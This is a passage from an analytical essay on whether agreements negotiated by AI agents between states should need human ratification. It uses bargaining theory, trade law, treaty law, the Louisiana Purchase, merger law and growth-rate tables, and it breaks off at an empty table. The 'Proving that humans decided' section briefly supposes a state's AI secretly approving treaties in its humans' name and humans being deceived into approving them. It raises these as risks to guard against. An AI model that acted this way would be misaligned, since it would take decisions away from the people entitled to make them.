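The third row shows that a legislature can demand too much. State B needs 20, so a legislature that holds out for 85 gets nothing. When both sides have equally demanding ratifiers, as in the last two rows, the constraints either cancel out or block the deal.

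American negotiators have used the tactic openly. During the talks on the Panama Canal Treaty, Putnam reports, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result. Putnam expects diplomats from a secure dictatorship to bargain less well than those from a democracy, because they cannot credibly claim that their public would block a deal. State B would be in the same position as the dictatorship because its AI has full authority.

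### When demanding ratifiers backfire

Putnam was equally interested in the deals that ratifiers destroy. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that one side or the other then rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator makes a promise in good faith but can't get it ratified. A government that fears the other side might defect this way will ask for extra concessions to cover the risk. It may also pretend to fear this to get those concessions. State A can therefore get worse terms if its legislature might not approve the deal.

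State A can also misjudge its partner. Suppose State B needs 45 units instead of 20 with probability *p*, and State A values having no deal at 20. If State A's ratifiers insist on 60, State A gets 70 when State B needs 20, but when State B needs 45 there is no deal and State A is left with 20. With its original minimum of 20, State A would get 50 in the first case and 37.5 in the second. Insisting on 60 therefore improves State A's average result only if *p* is below about 53 per cent.

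Formal work on what scholars call the Schelling conjecture has found similar limits. Most early models constrained only one side. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* constrains both, and finds that a negotiator under a tight constraint still gains when the other side's constraint is loose or moderate. But when the sides are unsure of each other's constraints, the result can be the opposite of what Schelling's argument predicts. Humphreys (2007) shows that negotiators benefit from division at home on issues where they disagree with each other, and from unity at home on issues where they agree.

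Elections can turn this bargaining advantage into a disadvantage. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models hawks who can renegotiate an agreement on better terms after an election because, unlike doves, they can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters choose candidates based on what they will do next, hawks may reject deals that would benefit both countries now, and in extreme cases may accept worse deals than doves would. This is presumably because a hawk's skill at renegotiation wins votes only while something remains to renegotiate. A legislature facing an election may therefore reject State A's missile treaty for electoral reasons.

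### Tests on European negotiations

In many European Union negotiations, some governments need difficult approval at home and others do not. König and Slapin studied the talks that produced the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. They took each government's positions on more than 200 issues and used an opinion poll of party voters to estimate what the parties in each national parliament wanted. They counted the areas in which each parliament would constrain its government, and treated governments with more constraints as more patient in the model of alternating offers described above. They then measured how far each predicted outcome was from the actual treaty.

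On matters of substance, the most accurate model predicted the treaty as the result of bargaining between the European Parliament, which had no ratifiers to satisfy, and Finland, the member state with the most parliamentary constraints. Its prediction missed the treaty by 0.70 on the study's scale, compared with 1.24 for a model in which the European Parliament proposed the best text that every state would accept. On institutions and procedures, the bargaining models had no advantage. The best of them missed by 1.09, and the proposal models missed by 1.01 and 1.03.

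The study's design assumes part of its conclusion. It treats constraints as patience, so a constrained government must do well within the model, and the evidence is only that such a model fits the treaty better on some issues. Still, the country results are suggestive. Denmark came closest to the final treaty on both kinds of issue. It needs either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum, and its voters had rejected the previous treaty in 1992, so the other governments had good reason to take its difficulties seriously. Governments with a sceptical parliament and moderate division at home did best, while deeply divided ones did badly. This pattern fits earlier theory that a hawkish legislature helps a government only up to a point, but it rests on a handful of countries.

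Evidence from ordinary European lawmaking gives the conjecture less support. In *Nash versus Schelling*, Bailer and Schneider (2006) added domestic constraints to a standard bargaining model in several ways, but this did little to improve its predictions. The version that combined institutional and ideological constraints did best, while versions based on ideology alone, or on whether governments had made threats, predicted poorly.

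One of their cases is a directive on chocolate. Belgium and France, under pressure from their chocolate makers, spent years delaying a plan to permit vegetable fats other than cocoa butter. The plan eventually went through, but the two governments won a condition that the fats come from developing countries.

*Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) gives more support to the idea that approval requirements can be an advantage. It attributes the EU's frequent successes against the United States to the institutions that bind European negotiators. Both sides had demanding domestic institutions, so any advantage must have come from differences between those institutions.

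### Fast-track trade authority

For decades, the United States has adjusted how much Congress may interfere with a finished trade agreement. The tariff mandates of 1934 worked while governments mostly bargained over tariffs. In the Kennedy Round of 1963–67, American negotiators also made commitments on customs valuation and on duties against goods sold below a fair price. Some members of Congress thought the president had exceeded his powers. The negotiators had agreed to give up the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused to abolish it, so other governments did not get a concession they had bargained for.

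Congress responded in the Trade Act of 1974 with a procedure called fast track. According to *Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2007), Congress may approve or reject an agreement but may not amend it. Each house may debate for at most 20 hours, and the whole process may take at most 90 legislative days. In return, the president must state his objectives in advance and consult Congress during the talks and again while drafting the law that carries out the agreement. Fast track therefore combines parallel review with a deadline, and Congress keeps the power to refuse.

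Conconi and colleagues built a model of two large countries, one of which must decide whether to adopt fast track, which stops its legislature from amending trade deals. Without fast track, it is as if the majority in Congress negotiated instead of the president. Since that majority is more protectionist than the president, it concedes less, and the United States gets better terms. The model predicts that members from districts that compete with imports will oppose fast track. Members from exporting districts may support or oppose it, because some of them gain when a tougher majority bargains for them.

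The authors tested these predictions on every vote in Congress to grant or extend fast track between 1974 and 2002. Members were significantly less likely to support it the more their districts specialised, relative to the country as a whole, in industries that compete with imports. The votes of less protectionist members also depended on the character of the majority, as the model implies. The version published in 2012 also reports strong support for the model.

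This is good evidence about how legislators vote but weaker evidence that the need for approval wins better terms, because the test did not compare the concessions that American negotiators obtained with and without fast track. Congress may also have another reason to give up its power to amend. In the model in *When Is It Optimal to Delegate* (Celik, Karabay and McLaren, 2015), members use fast track to stop themselves from competing for protection for their own districts, a contest that harms them all. If that is the main reason, the votes are weaker evidence about bargaining with other countries.

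The record of completed trade deals shows that a difficult partner can lose agreements. Conconi and colleagues noted in an article for the economics website VoxEU that every free trade agreement the United States had signed since 1974, except the one with Jordan, had gone through fast track. President Clinton lacked this authority from 1994, and the House voted 243 to 180 against giving it to him in 1998. Chile concluded its agreement with the United States in 2003, after the House had voted 215 to 212 to restore fast track. The timing fits the argument that partners stay away when Congress can rewrite the terms, although a president without fast track may also have put less effort into starting talks. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati warned that without fast track the United States would fall behind in a race for bilateral deals, the same danger State A faces from State C.

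A Senate committee reported in 1974 that foreign governments were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance that Congress would consider the agreements within a definite time. Given that assurance and a vote without amendments, these partners did not insist on full authority and accepted a wait that could be much longer than State A's thirty days. Predictability seems to have mattered more to them than speed, though none of them could turn to a rival partner whose AI could sign overnight.

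Congress could withdraw this assurance, and it did so for Colombia. American and Colombian negotiators signed a trade agreement in November 2006, but in April 2008 Congress suspended the 90-day limit for that agreement, leaving Colombia with no date for a vote. A legislature can lift a deadline it sets for itself, which is one reason to put the deadline in the agreement.

### Whether a fixed minimum would do as well

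Schelling's own example contains the main reply to his argument. The buyer's agent may sign at $16,000 on the spot without going back to the board, and his strength comes from the limit on his authority. State A could likewise write a minimum of 60 into its AI's mandate, show the mandate to State B, and collect 70 units overnight. On this reasoning, a state that wants bargaining strength should fix a limit and skip the review.

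A mandate can strengthen a negotiator even more than ratification does. Legislators vote on the text in front of them, and the alternative is usually no agreement. If they would privately accept 20, they have every reason to accept State B's offer of 50, and a shrewd rival will ignore their claim that they need 60. Ratification helps a negotiator only if the legislators really would reject the lower offer. An AI that cannot accept less than 60 will reject 50 even if the legislators would have taken it.

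But Schelling said a limit works only if the other side can see it and believes that nobody will change it in time. The house seller gives in because the directors cannot meet for months. If State A's officials can rewrite their AI's instructions in a minute, State B's AI will wait for them to do so. State A could make its minimum believable by putting it into a statute that only its legislature can amend, but this works because the legislature is slow, so State A would still be relying on the slowness that instant agreement was supposed to remove.

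A state that fixes its minimum in advance also does so without knowing the other side's. Schelling imagined two parties bargaining by letter, each of whom posts a binding final offer before the other's arrives. Both are then committed to incompatible positions, and no sale takes place. If States A and B each give their AIs a minimum of 60 just before the talks, the AIs will find within seconds that they cannot agree, although both states would have accepted 50. Their governments would then have to relax the mandates, and the first to do so would lose the advantage.

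Ratification is most clearly useful when an agreement covers many issues. Putnam observes that binding instructions can rule out deals that both countries would have approved. Suppose State A's AI might negotiate either a treaty based on inspections or one based on satellite monitoring. Forty-five per cent of State A's legislators would accept only inspections, another 45 per cent would accept only satellites, and the remaining 10 per cent prefer satellites but would accept either. Each treaty would pass with 55 per cent if it came up alone. But if the legislators had to choose binding instructions beforehand, they would vote 55 to 45 for satellites, and there would be no treaty if State B would agree only to inspections.

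American experience supports this. Congress replaced tariff mandates with fast track when trade talks moved into areas too complex for limits set in advance, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. A range of permissible antidumping rules is harder to write down than a range of permissible tariffs. AI negotiators that can search thousands of packages are likely to make this problem worse, because they will find trades between issues that no legislator had thought to connect.

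Ratification therefore adds a judgment on the finished text, including the terms that nobody foresaw. It does so only if the ratifiers can understand what they read, since *Formal and Real Authority* argues that a poorly informed principal does best to rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposals. For a merger, this judgment could be very valuable. A mandate might require that State A start with 60 per cent of the weight in the joint successor but not specify how later observations may shift that weight. An AI could follow the mandate to the letter and still accept a rule that left State A with 10 per cent.

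## The case for writing ratification into the agreement

States A and B could let their AIs negotiate quickly and still give their legislators time to vote by writing the ratification vote into the treaty. Suppose the AIs agree on missile limits overnight, as before, but under the new terms the treaty binds neither state until humans in both have accepted it.

The interim terms take effect on the first morning. Neither state may add launchers near the border or sign a deal with State C that conflicts with the treaty. State A's legislators begin their hearings, and a council of ministers in State B reads the same text. Both bodies must answer by the thirtieth day. If both accept, the whole treaty takes effect. If either rejects it or misses the deadline, the treaty and the interim terms lapse, and both states are free to deal with State C.

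A conditional contract gives a slow party most of the advantage of speed, because it commits the other party from the first day. If State A is bidding for State C's minerals, the contract could require State C to hold them for thirty days and State A to pay a deposit, which State C would keep if the legislature voted no. The deposit would buy State A time to deliberate, probably for less than the extra it would otherwise have had to bid.

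Such interim terms also change the delegation game, where *g* is the gain from being the only state to delegate and *l* is the loss from being the only one that still ratifies. With *g* at 3, *l* at 4 and a loss of 2 from a bad agreement, the game was a prisoner's dilemma. If the terms cut both *g* and *l* to 1, a state whose rival ratifies gets 0 by ratifying and −1 by delegating, while a state whose rival delegates gets −1 by ratifying and −2 by delegating. Each state then does better by keeping ratification, whatever the other does.

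The interim terms bind State A before its legislators have voted on them, so its AI needs a mandate to agree to them. A short statute could let the AI promise that State A will refrain from listed actions for up to sixty days. Legislators should find this easier to write than a mandate for the final deal, because they only have to imagine what could go wrong in two months.

In a merger, the interim terms could let engineers build and test the joint successor but forbid them to connect it to anything either state controls. Even then, some steps are hard to reverse. State A may have to reveal how its AI works so that State B can check the successor, and State B will still know this if State A's legislature rejects the merger.

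The negotiators must also decide what happens if a measure is neither approved nor rejected in time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a ban on developing superintelligence and an agency to enforce it. The agency's head could change certain technical limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. A request to carry out a medium-sized AI training run, by contrast, would count as approved if the agency did not respond within thirty days. The first rule suits an urgent measure such as a freeze on launchers. A merger should count as rejected if the legislature does not respond, because otherwise a legislature that a crisis had kept from meeting could permanently lose control.

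### What treaty law already provides

States can already do most of this under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, in force since 1980). Under Article 14, a state consents by ratification if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, or if the state's representative signs subject to ratification. State A can therefore preserve its legislature's vote by adding "subject to ratification" to its signature, even if State B is ready to be bound by signature alone.

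It is still safer to write the ratification condition into the agreement. Article 27 bars a state from using its internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty, with an exception for laws on who may conclude treaties. If State A's AI signed without any reservation and State B had good reason to think the AI was entitled to do so, State A's constitution might be a weak defence.

Article 18 provides a basic interim term. A state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has already given its consent has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". State B would therefore have to respect the treaty's purpose during State A's hearings, unless they unduly delayed its entry into force.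 The duty is also vague. It is unclear, for example, whether building four extra launchers, which State B could scrap later, would defeat the purpose of a missile treaty.

For a precise freeze, the negotiators could use Article 25, which lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Either state can end provisional application by notifying the other that it doesn't intend to join, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The negotiators might therefore require a week's notice, so that State B could not withdraw and move launchers on the same day. The ratification deadline would also take effect as soon as the negotiators adopt the text, because Article 24 applies clauses on consent and entry into force from that point.

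The convention refers throughout to a "person" who represents a state, so an AI may not qualify. A minister might therefore have to sign the text in the morning. This would take an hour and ensure that at least one human had seen the interim terms before they took effect.

Under Article 8, if someone without authority to represent a state concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. A negotiator can therefore take an unexpected opportunity and let the government decide whether to accept the agreement. Two American envoys did something similar in 1803, long before the convention.

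### The Louisiana Purchase

In March 1803, Secretary of State James Madison instructed Robert Livingston and James Monroe to negotiate with France over the Mississippi River and the territory to its east (*Letter from James Madison to Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*). The most hopeful Americans expected to get New Orleans and the Floridas. But Napoleon, who was about to resume war with Britain, offered to sell all of Louisiana. According to the editor's introduction to *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Breckinridge*, the envoys accepted almost instantly, without authority. The purchase cost $15 million, more than the annual federal budget, and roughly doubled the size of the country.

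The envoys had no time to ask for new instructions. The treaty, dated 30 April, took 75 days to reach Washington, arriving on 14 July, and a reply would have needed another Atlantic crossing. In the Department of State's *To Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*, dated 29 July, Madison approved what they had done and explained that their instructions did not mention the land west of the river because nobody had thought the United States had any chance of getting so much. The envoys' mandate did not cover the best offer they received, but ratification let their government accept it anyway.

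The treaty gave the two governments six months from signature to exchange ratifications, according to the transcription in the National Archives' *The Louisiana Purchase*. French officials would hand over the military posts only after the American president had ratified, and only if Napoleon had already done so. The United States would deliver the bonds, which paid for most of the purchase, after ratifications were exchanged and it had taken possession. As a result, neither side had to give up anything it could not easily get back while approval was pending.

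France ratified on 22 May, but Napoleon soon began to regret the sale. On 2 June, Livingston wrote to President Jefferson that Napoleon was less pleased with the treaty than before he ratified it. Townsend reports in *Ratify quickly!* that Livingston warned against any delay, and above all against changing the form of the ratification, because the French would seize "the slightest pretence" to undo the treaty. The Americans' slower procedure gave France months to look for a way out.

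Jefferson called Congress to meet on 17 October, less than two weeks before the deadline. In his *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Louisiana Purchase Treaty* that day, he told the senators that the French ratification was already in Washington and ready to exchange. The Senate consented on 20 October and the governments exchanged ratifications the next day, nine days before the deadline, according to the official notes to the *Treaty for the Cession of Louisiana*.

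This record partly supports conditional signature. The envoys secured a fleeting offer, humans at home then approved it, and the agreed deadline made it harder for France to complain of delay. But the Senate's review was very limited, since senators formally had the text for only three of the 173 days between the date on the treaty and the vote.

Jefferson had serious constitutional doubts but chose not to press them. He told Breckinridge, a senator, that the executive had "done an act beyond the Constitution". He compared himself to a guardian who invests a ward's money in neighbouring land and must accept that the ward, once of age, may disavow the purchase. Six days later he told Madison, in a letter reproduced in *Louisiana difficulties*, that the less they said about the constitutional difficulties the better. By September, in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Wilson Carey Nicholas*,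 he wanted Congress to act "with as little debate as possible" because the French might declare the treaty void if the Americans gave them any excuse.

The hurry led to flaws in the text. The French preamble gives 1793 as the date of a treaty signed in 1795. More seriously, the territory's limits were unclear, and Madison had to ask the envoys what the negotiators had understood them to be. The government played down the question during ratification, and discussion continued for fifteen years. A legislature under the same pressure might vote for a 60–40 merger without asking how the weights could change later.

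The threat to the deal may have been weaker than the Americans feared. Some have argued that the purchase succeeded because Napoleon needed to sell, a view Parsons describes and rejects in *The Letters of Robert R. Livingston*. If that view is right, the senators could have taken longer. But they could not have known this in October 1803, and a legislature facing a rival's AI will often be just as unsure whether the other side is bluffing.

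### Company mergers

Companies routinely sign agreements first and seek approval later. In a typical merger of public companies, the boards sign an agreement and the shareholders vote on it weeks or months afterwards. Until the merger closes, interim covenants (promises about how to run the business) may stop the company being bought from selling a factory or taking on large debts. If that company accepts a better offer, it usually pays the first buyer a break-up fee.

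A Delaware case from 2003 tested how far a buyer may go in making the vote certain. NCS Healthcare, a pharmacy company, had defaulted on about $350 million of debt. Genesis Health Ventures, which wanted to buy NCS, had recently lost another company to a last-minute bid by its rival Omnicare and insisted on a deal that Omnicare could not break. According to the court's opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc* (FindLaw), NCS agreed to negotiate only with Genesis for several weeks, so it could not return Omnicare's calls when Omnicare asked to discuss an offer of $3 a share.

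Genesis then gave NCS until midnight on 28 July 2002 to accept an improved bid worth about $1.60 a share. According to *Omnicare's Silver Lining* (Laster, 2012), the NCS board agreed, fearing that Genesis would leave and noting that Omnicare still wanted to inspect NCS's books. The merger agreement required a shareholder vote even if the board changed its mind. But two founders with a majority of the votes had already promised to vote yes, so the result was certain.

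Omnicare later offered $3.50 a share without conditions. The NCS board withdrew its support for the Genesis merger but could not stop it, and the Delaware Supreme Court then blocked it by three votes to two. The court held that shareholders had no real choice, because votes had been promised in advance, a shareholder vote was mandatory, and the agreement did not let the board withdraw even if its duty to shareholders required it. Genesis, which had called its July bid final, raised its offer to $3.50, but Omnicare won with $5.50 in cash, more than three times the price the board had first accepted.

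The two dissenting judges thought the majority had judged the board with hindsight. Chief Justice Veasey argued that there would have been no Genesis deal without the locked vote, and NCS had no other firm offer in July. He also argued that a buyer may pay more if it is sure of completing the purchase. State B could make the same argument for refusing to negotiate with a state whose legislature might reject the agreement.

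But Laster thinks the ruling strengthened directors by taking away their power to promise the result of a vote. A board can now tell an insistent buyer that the law forbids it to guarantee shareholder approval, which is Schelling's argument about the power to bind oneself. If States A and B agreed that no AI could promise the result of a human vote, neither could demand such a promise from the other. But the Delaware ruling works because a court can enforce it, and two powerful states may have no court above them.

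Buyers who want speed can make a tender offer, asking shareholders directly to sell their shares instead of waiting for a shareholders' meeting, though they tend to pay a larger premium. Offenberg and Pirinsky (2015), in *How Do Acquirers Choose between Mergers and Tender Offers?*, found that buyers use tender offers more when competition for the target is stronger and when fewer outside obstacles, such as regulatory approval, would delay the deal. This suggests that instant consent matters most when competition is strong and nothing else is holding up the deal.

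### Who gains from the right to withdraw

If one party is bound to a deal while the other can still refuse, the second party holds a free option, meaning it can complete or drop the deal and has paid nothing for that right. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to each of States A and B. State B is bound at once, but State A has thirty days to decide. During that time, the deal's value to State A rises or falls by 15, with equal probability, while its value to State B stays the same.

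If the value rises, State A completes a deal worth 25. If it falls, State A would lose 5 on the deal, so it withdraws and gets nothing. Its expected value is therefore (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5, up from 10. State B gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected value falls to 5. State A gains 2.5 from the right to withdraw and State B loses 5, so the two together are worse off.

But if State A must pay an exit fee of more than 5, it does better to complete the deal even after the value has fallen.

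| Exit fee paid to State B | What State A does if the value falls | State A expects | State B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withdraws | 12.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | Withdraws and pays | 10.5 | 7 | 17.5 |
| 6 | Completes the deal | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A fee can also be too high. If the possible swing is 25 instead of 15, State A loses 15 on the deal in the bad case, while State B still gains only 10. The two states are then better off in total if State A withdraws, but a fee of 16 would make it go ahead. A fee of 10, equal to what State B loses from a withdrawal, works for both swings. State A completes the deal when the swing is 15, because withdrawing would cost more, and withdraws when it is 25, paying 10 to avoid losing 15 and leaving State B no worse off.

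The fee must also be low enough that legislators can still reject the deal. A fee of 10 would not stop them from rejecting a merger in which their country could lose everything. But if rejection meant giving State B half of State A's computer chips, they might approve a merger they thought dangerous, and their vote would be little freer than the one the Delaware court struck down. For high-stakes agreements, the AIs could waive the fee when a legislature rejects the deal within the first week. State B would then learn of the rejection early, and State A would have less time to see how the deal was turning out.

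A shorter review makes the option less valuable in any case. If the deal's value moves like a share price, the typical movement grows with the square root of time, so a swing of 15 over thirty days corresponds to about 7 over a week. After a bad week, the deal would still be worth about 3 to State A, so it would have no reason to withdraw.

Ratification on both sides gives State B the same right as State A, but that right is useless to State B if only State A's value changes, because State B never wants to leave. If both values can rise or fall by 15, the result depends on whether they move together.

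| How the values move | Each expects if both are bound at once | Each expects if both may withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 10 | 12.5 |
| Independently | 10 | 6.25 |
| In opposite directions | 10 | 0 |

If the values move together, both states want to complete the deal or both want to drop it, so mutual ratification helps them. A discovery about whether inspections work might affect both this way. If the values move independently, both states want the deal only a quarter of the time. If they move in opposite directions, one state always wants to leave and the deal never goes through. This last case is a danger when military power is at stake, because news that makes a treaty better for State A may make it worse for State B.

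Fast negotiators could rescue some of these deals. When the treaty is worth 25 to State A and −5 to State B, a payment of 15 from State A leaves each with 10. The two AIs could work out this payment in seconds, but it would change the text and might need a new vote. They could avoid a new vote by putting a formula for such payments in the original treaty, so that the humans approve the formula. The formula would have to depend on something both sides can observe, such as the price of a mineral, because otherwise each state would exaggerate its losses.

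### Outsiders

An agreement between States A and B does not bind State C, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. During the thirty days, State C can arm, offer State B better terms, or attack either state. Some financial exchanges remove the fastest traders' advantage, but they can do this because everyone who trades there must follow their rules.

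States A and B can protect themselves against some of this by promising to defend each other during the review or inviting State C to join the freeze. News of a conditional deal may also deter an outsider. In May 1803, the American minister in London reported that Britain was thinking of seizing New Orleans if war came. Five months before the Senate voted, the envoys in Paris quickly let him tell the British that France had ceded Louisiana to the United States.

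Exclusivity is harder to get right. If State B agrees not to hear offers from State C for thirty days, its ministers could approve a treaty without knowing that a better one was available, as NCS did. The states could instead agree not to sign conflicting treaties but remain free to hear other offers and report them to their ratifiers. State A would lose some security, because State B's ministers might then vote no, but they would be making an informed choice.

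For agreements about AI itself, the delay for ratification matters less if outsiders are far behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On those figures, a thirty-day freeze by both countries would use up about a twenty-fourth of their lead. Repeated freezes would use up more, and the lead could shrink quickly if other countries obtained the leaders' software.

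### Proving that humans decided

State B also needs some assurance that State A's humans made the decision themselves. A recorded vote in an open legislature is easy to observe, but it is much harder to tell whether a company's board or a secretive government has considered a text or whether its AI has produced the approval. If State A's AI could secretly approve treaties in its humans' name, State A would have a negotiator with full authority while State B still had to wait for its ministers.

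The treaty could require named officials to sign in person, in front of the other state's diplomats, after a minimum number of days. It could also require each legislature to publish the text it voted on, so both sides could check that the versions matched. These measures can prove that people took part and had time to read the text, but not that they understood it. Fiction writers have already imagined humans being deceived into approving AI treaties.

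Even if both governments set up the procedure honestly, each would be tempted to shorten its hearings until they were a formality, because faster approval wins deals with outsiders. A minimum review period limits this by preventing either state from gaining an advantage over the other by rushing.

### Enforcing the interim terms

The freeze helps State A only if State B obeys it. Suppose State B secretly moves ten launchers to the border in the second week. If State A discovers this on the fortieth day, the freeze is already over and State B has kept its advantage. The draft treaty on superintelligence has a faster procedure for disputes. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the agency's council approves an inspection, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the approval. These steps could fit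 inside a thirty-day review, but they would still be too slow to stop someone from copying an AI system overnight.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests designing states' AI agents to carry out their principals' instructions but refuse any that would break a designated treaty. States could then make commitments about what their agents will do, with less need for intrusive inspections that expose military secrets. The proposal concerns agents that carry out a state's work, and largely sets aside those that negotiate or draft treaties.

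It could still help with conditional signature. When the two negotiators agree on the missile treaty, each state could load the interim terms into the systems that run its launchers, factories and supply lines. If a general in State B ordered a launcher to the border, the system would block the order. The same systems could also block the start of the main treaty, or the transfer of control to a joint successor, until they received proof that both groups of humans had voted yes.

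This still leaves a problem of trust, because State A must know that State B's systems contain the interim terms and that State B has no other systems, or human truck drivers, to move the launchers instead. Both states' systems must also interpret the treaty the same way. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having them apply the interpretive rules of the Vienna Convention, which look to the ordinary meaning of the words in light of the treaty's purpose, or giving particular treaties their own rules and arbitrators. A numerical limit on launchers would be much easier for a machine to apply than the duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose.

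States would also need a way to switch off the refusals. If State C attacked, State A's officials might have to move launchers that same day, whatever notice the interim terms required. An emergency exception would let them move the launchers, but State B could also use it by falsely claiming an emergency. The states might make the system notify the other side automatically whenever officials used the exception, so that either state could abandon the freeze if it thought the other's claim was false.

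### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have spoken publicly about human control, but not about ratifying agreements that AIs negotiate. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said in its summary that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The summary recorded a political commitment but set out no procedure for checking whether either country kept it.

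After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

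The 2024 commitment is narrow and in writing. Bessent's version of the 2026 agreement covers much more, but it rests on an official's account. Neither defines what a human must do to be in control or involved, so a general who approves an AI's plan in two seconds might count, and so might a legislature that debates a treaty for a month. A merger of two countries' AI systems might not count as a "military decision", although it could settle the balance of power between them. A ratification clause would have to specify who must decide, what text they must see and how long they must have, and both governments would have to sign it.

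## How much is lost while humans decide

A ratification clause has to limit how long humans may take to decide, and a sensible limit depends on how quickly the deal loses value in the meantime. People who fear slow approval usually imagine a world that changes drastically within a month, while defenders of ratification have in mind something closer to the present, when a month is a short time to ratify a treaty.

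Suppose a treaty would open a stretch of seabed to State A, which would build factories there and use them to build more factories, doubling its holdings every *D* days. If the legislature takes *T* days to approve the treaty, State A starts *T* days late. As long as the growth continues it stays *T* days behind, so at any later date it has only 2^(−*T*/*D*) of what it could have had. The share it loses is:

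loss = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*D*)

| Opportunities double every | Lost in a one-day review | Lost in a thirty-day review | Longest review that loses no more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.01% | 0.3% | About 18 months |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 5.5% | 27 days |
| 30 days | 2.3% | 50% | About 2 days |

The share lost depends only on the ratio of the decision time *T* to the doubling time *D*. Suppose a legislature takes thirty days to decide when opportunities double every twenty years. To lose the same share when they double every year, it would have to decide in a day and a half, and when they double every thirty days, in about three hours.

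Delays also add up when each agreement depends on the one before. If State A needs twelve treaties in a row, each with its own thirty-day review, it falls almost a year behind. With yearly doubling, it then has only a little over half of what it would otherwise have had. It could avoid most of this delay by approving several treaties together, or by giving its AI a mandate for the minor ones.

### Limits to growth

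The formula gives the loss only while growth continues, and growth on a finite seabed has to stop. Suppose there is room for 1,000 factories and State A starts with one. If the number doubles every year, State A fills the seabed in about ten years, and a month of legislative hearings would delay that by a month. If the factories then run for a century, State A loses roughly one month's output to the review, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

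Bostrom's estimate of the loss from delay was much smaller than 5.5 per cent because a late start removes only a tiny fraction of a period lasting billions of years.

When growth has a limit, a delay loses more if a rival is filling the same space. Suppose States A and B can both build on the seabed and would have ended up with half each. If only State A waits thirty days, it ends up with 48.6 per cent if both states' holdings double every year, or a third if they double every thirty days. State A never gets the difference back, because no empty seabed remains.

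If both states wait, each still gets half. They reach every stage a month later than they could have, but neither gains on the other. In a missile treaty, each state mainly cares about its strength relative to its neighbour, so a shared delay may do almost no harm to either.

### How fast opportunities might grow

The human economy now doubles about every twenty years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how companies might soon build superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI systems spend 2028 running special economic zones where robots build factories that make more robots. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. As a rough check, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a modern car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

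They think much faster growth is possible eventually, since some plants and insects double in weeks. The fastest case they imagine is machinery that spreads across the oceans like algae and doubles twice a day. At that rate, an hour of debate would forfeit as much growth as a month of hearings would if doubling took a year.

The same group, AI Futures Project, has since published *AI 2040* (2026), which recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, world output still rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every sixteen months on average. Countries agree to limit growth to at most one doubling a year. If governments can negotiate such a limit, *D* is partly their choice, and they could set it with regard to how long their legislatures need to decide.

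*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches similar figures from industrial records. It assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that no other technology improves. It uses American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast they could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. After allowances for poorer ores, the cost of replacing fossil fuels and the time needed to build factories, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if plants run around the clock with normal maintenance stops, and in nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times are about 2.2 and 1.2 years. These are long-run rates, and the United States would first need several years to shift its economy towards mining, metals and machinery.

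In one of its examples, two countries start out equal, and each could double its output in about ten months by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has twice the output of the second after two years. A thirty-day review at the first country's growth rate would leave its output about 6 per cent lower, so how much a country saves could matter far more than how long its legislature debates one treaty.

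Most economists expect far slower growth than this. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year in the United States, or one doubling in 28 years. When asked to suppose that AI would surpass humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the experts still expected growth of only about 4 per cent.

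Other estimates fall in between. RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. In the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and leave out advances in robotics, which drive the growth in *AI 2027*.

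| Estimate | Doubling time | Lost in a thirty-day review |
|---|---|---|
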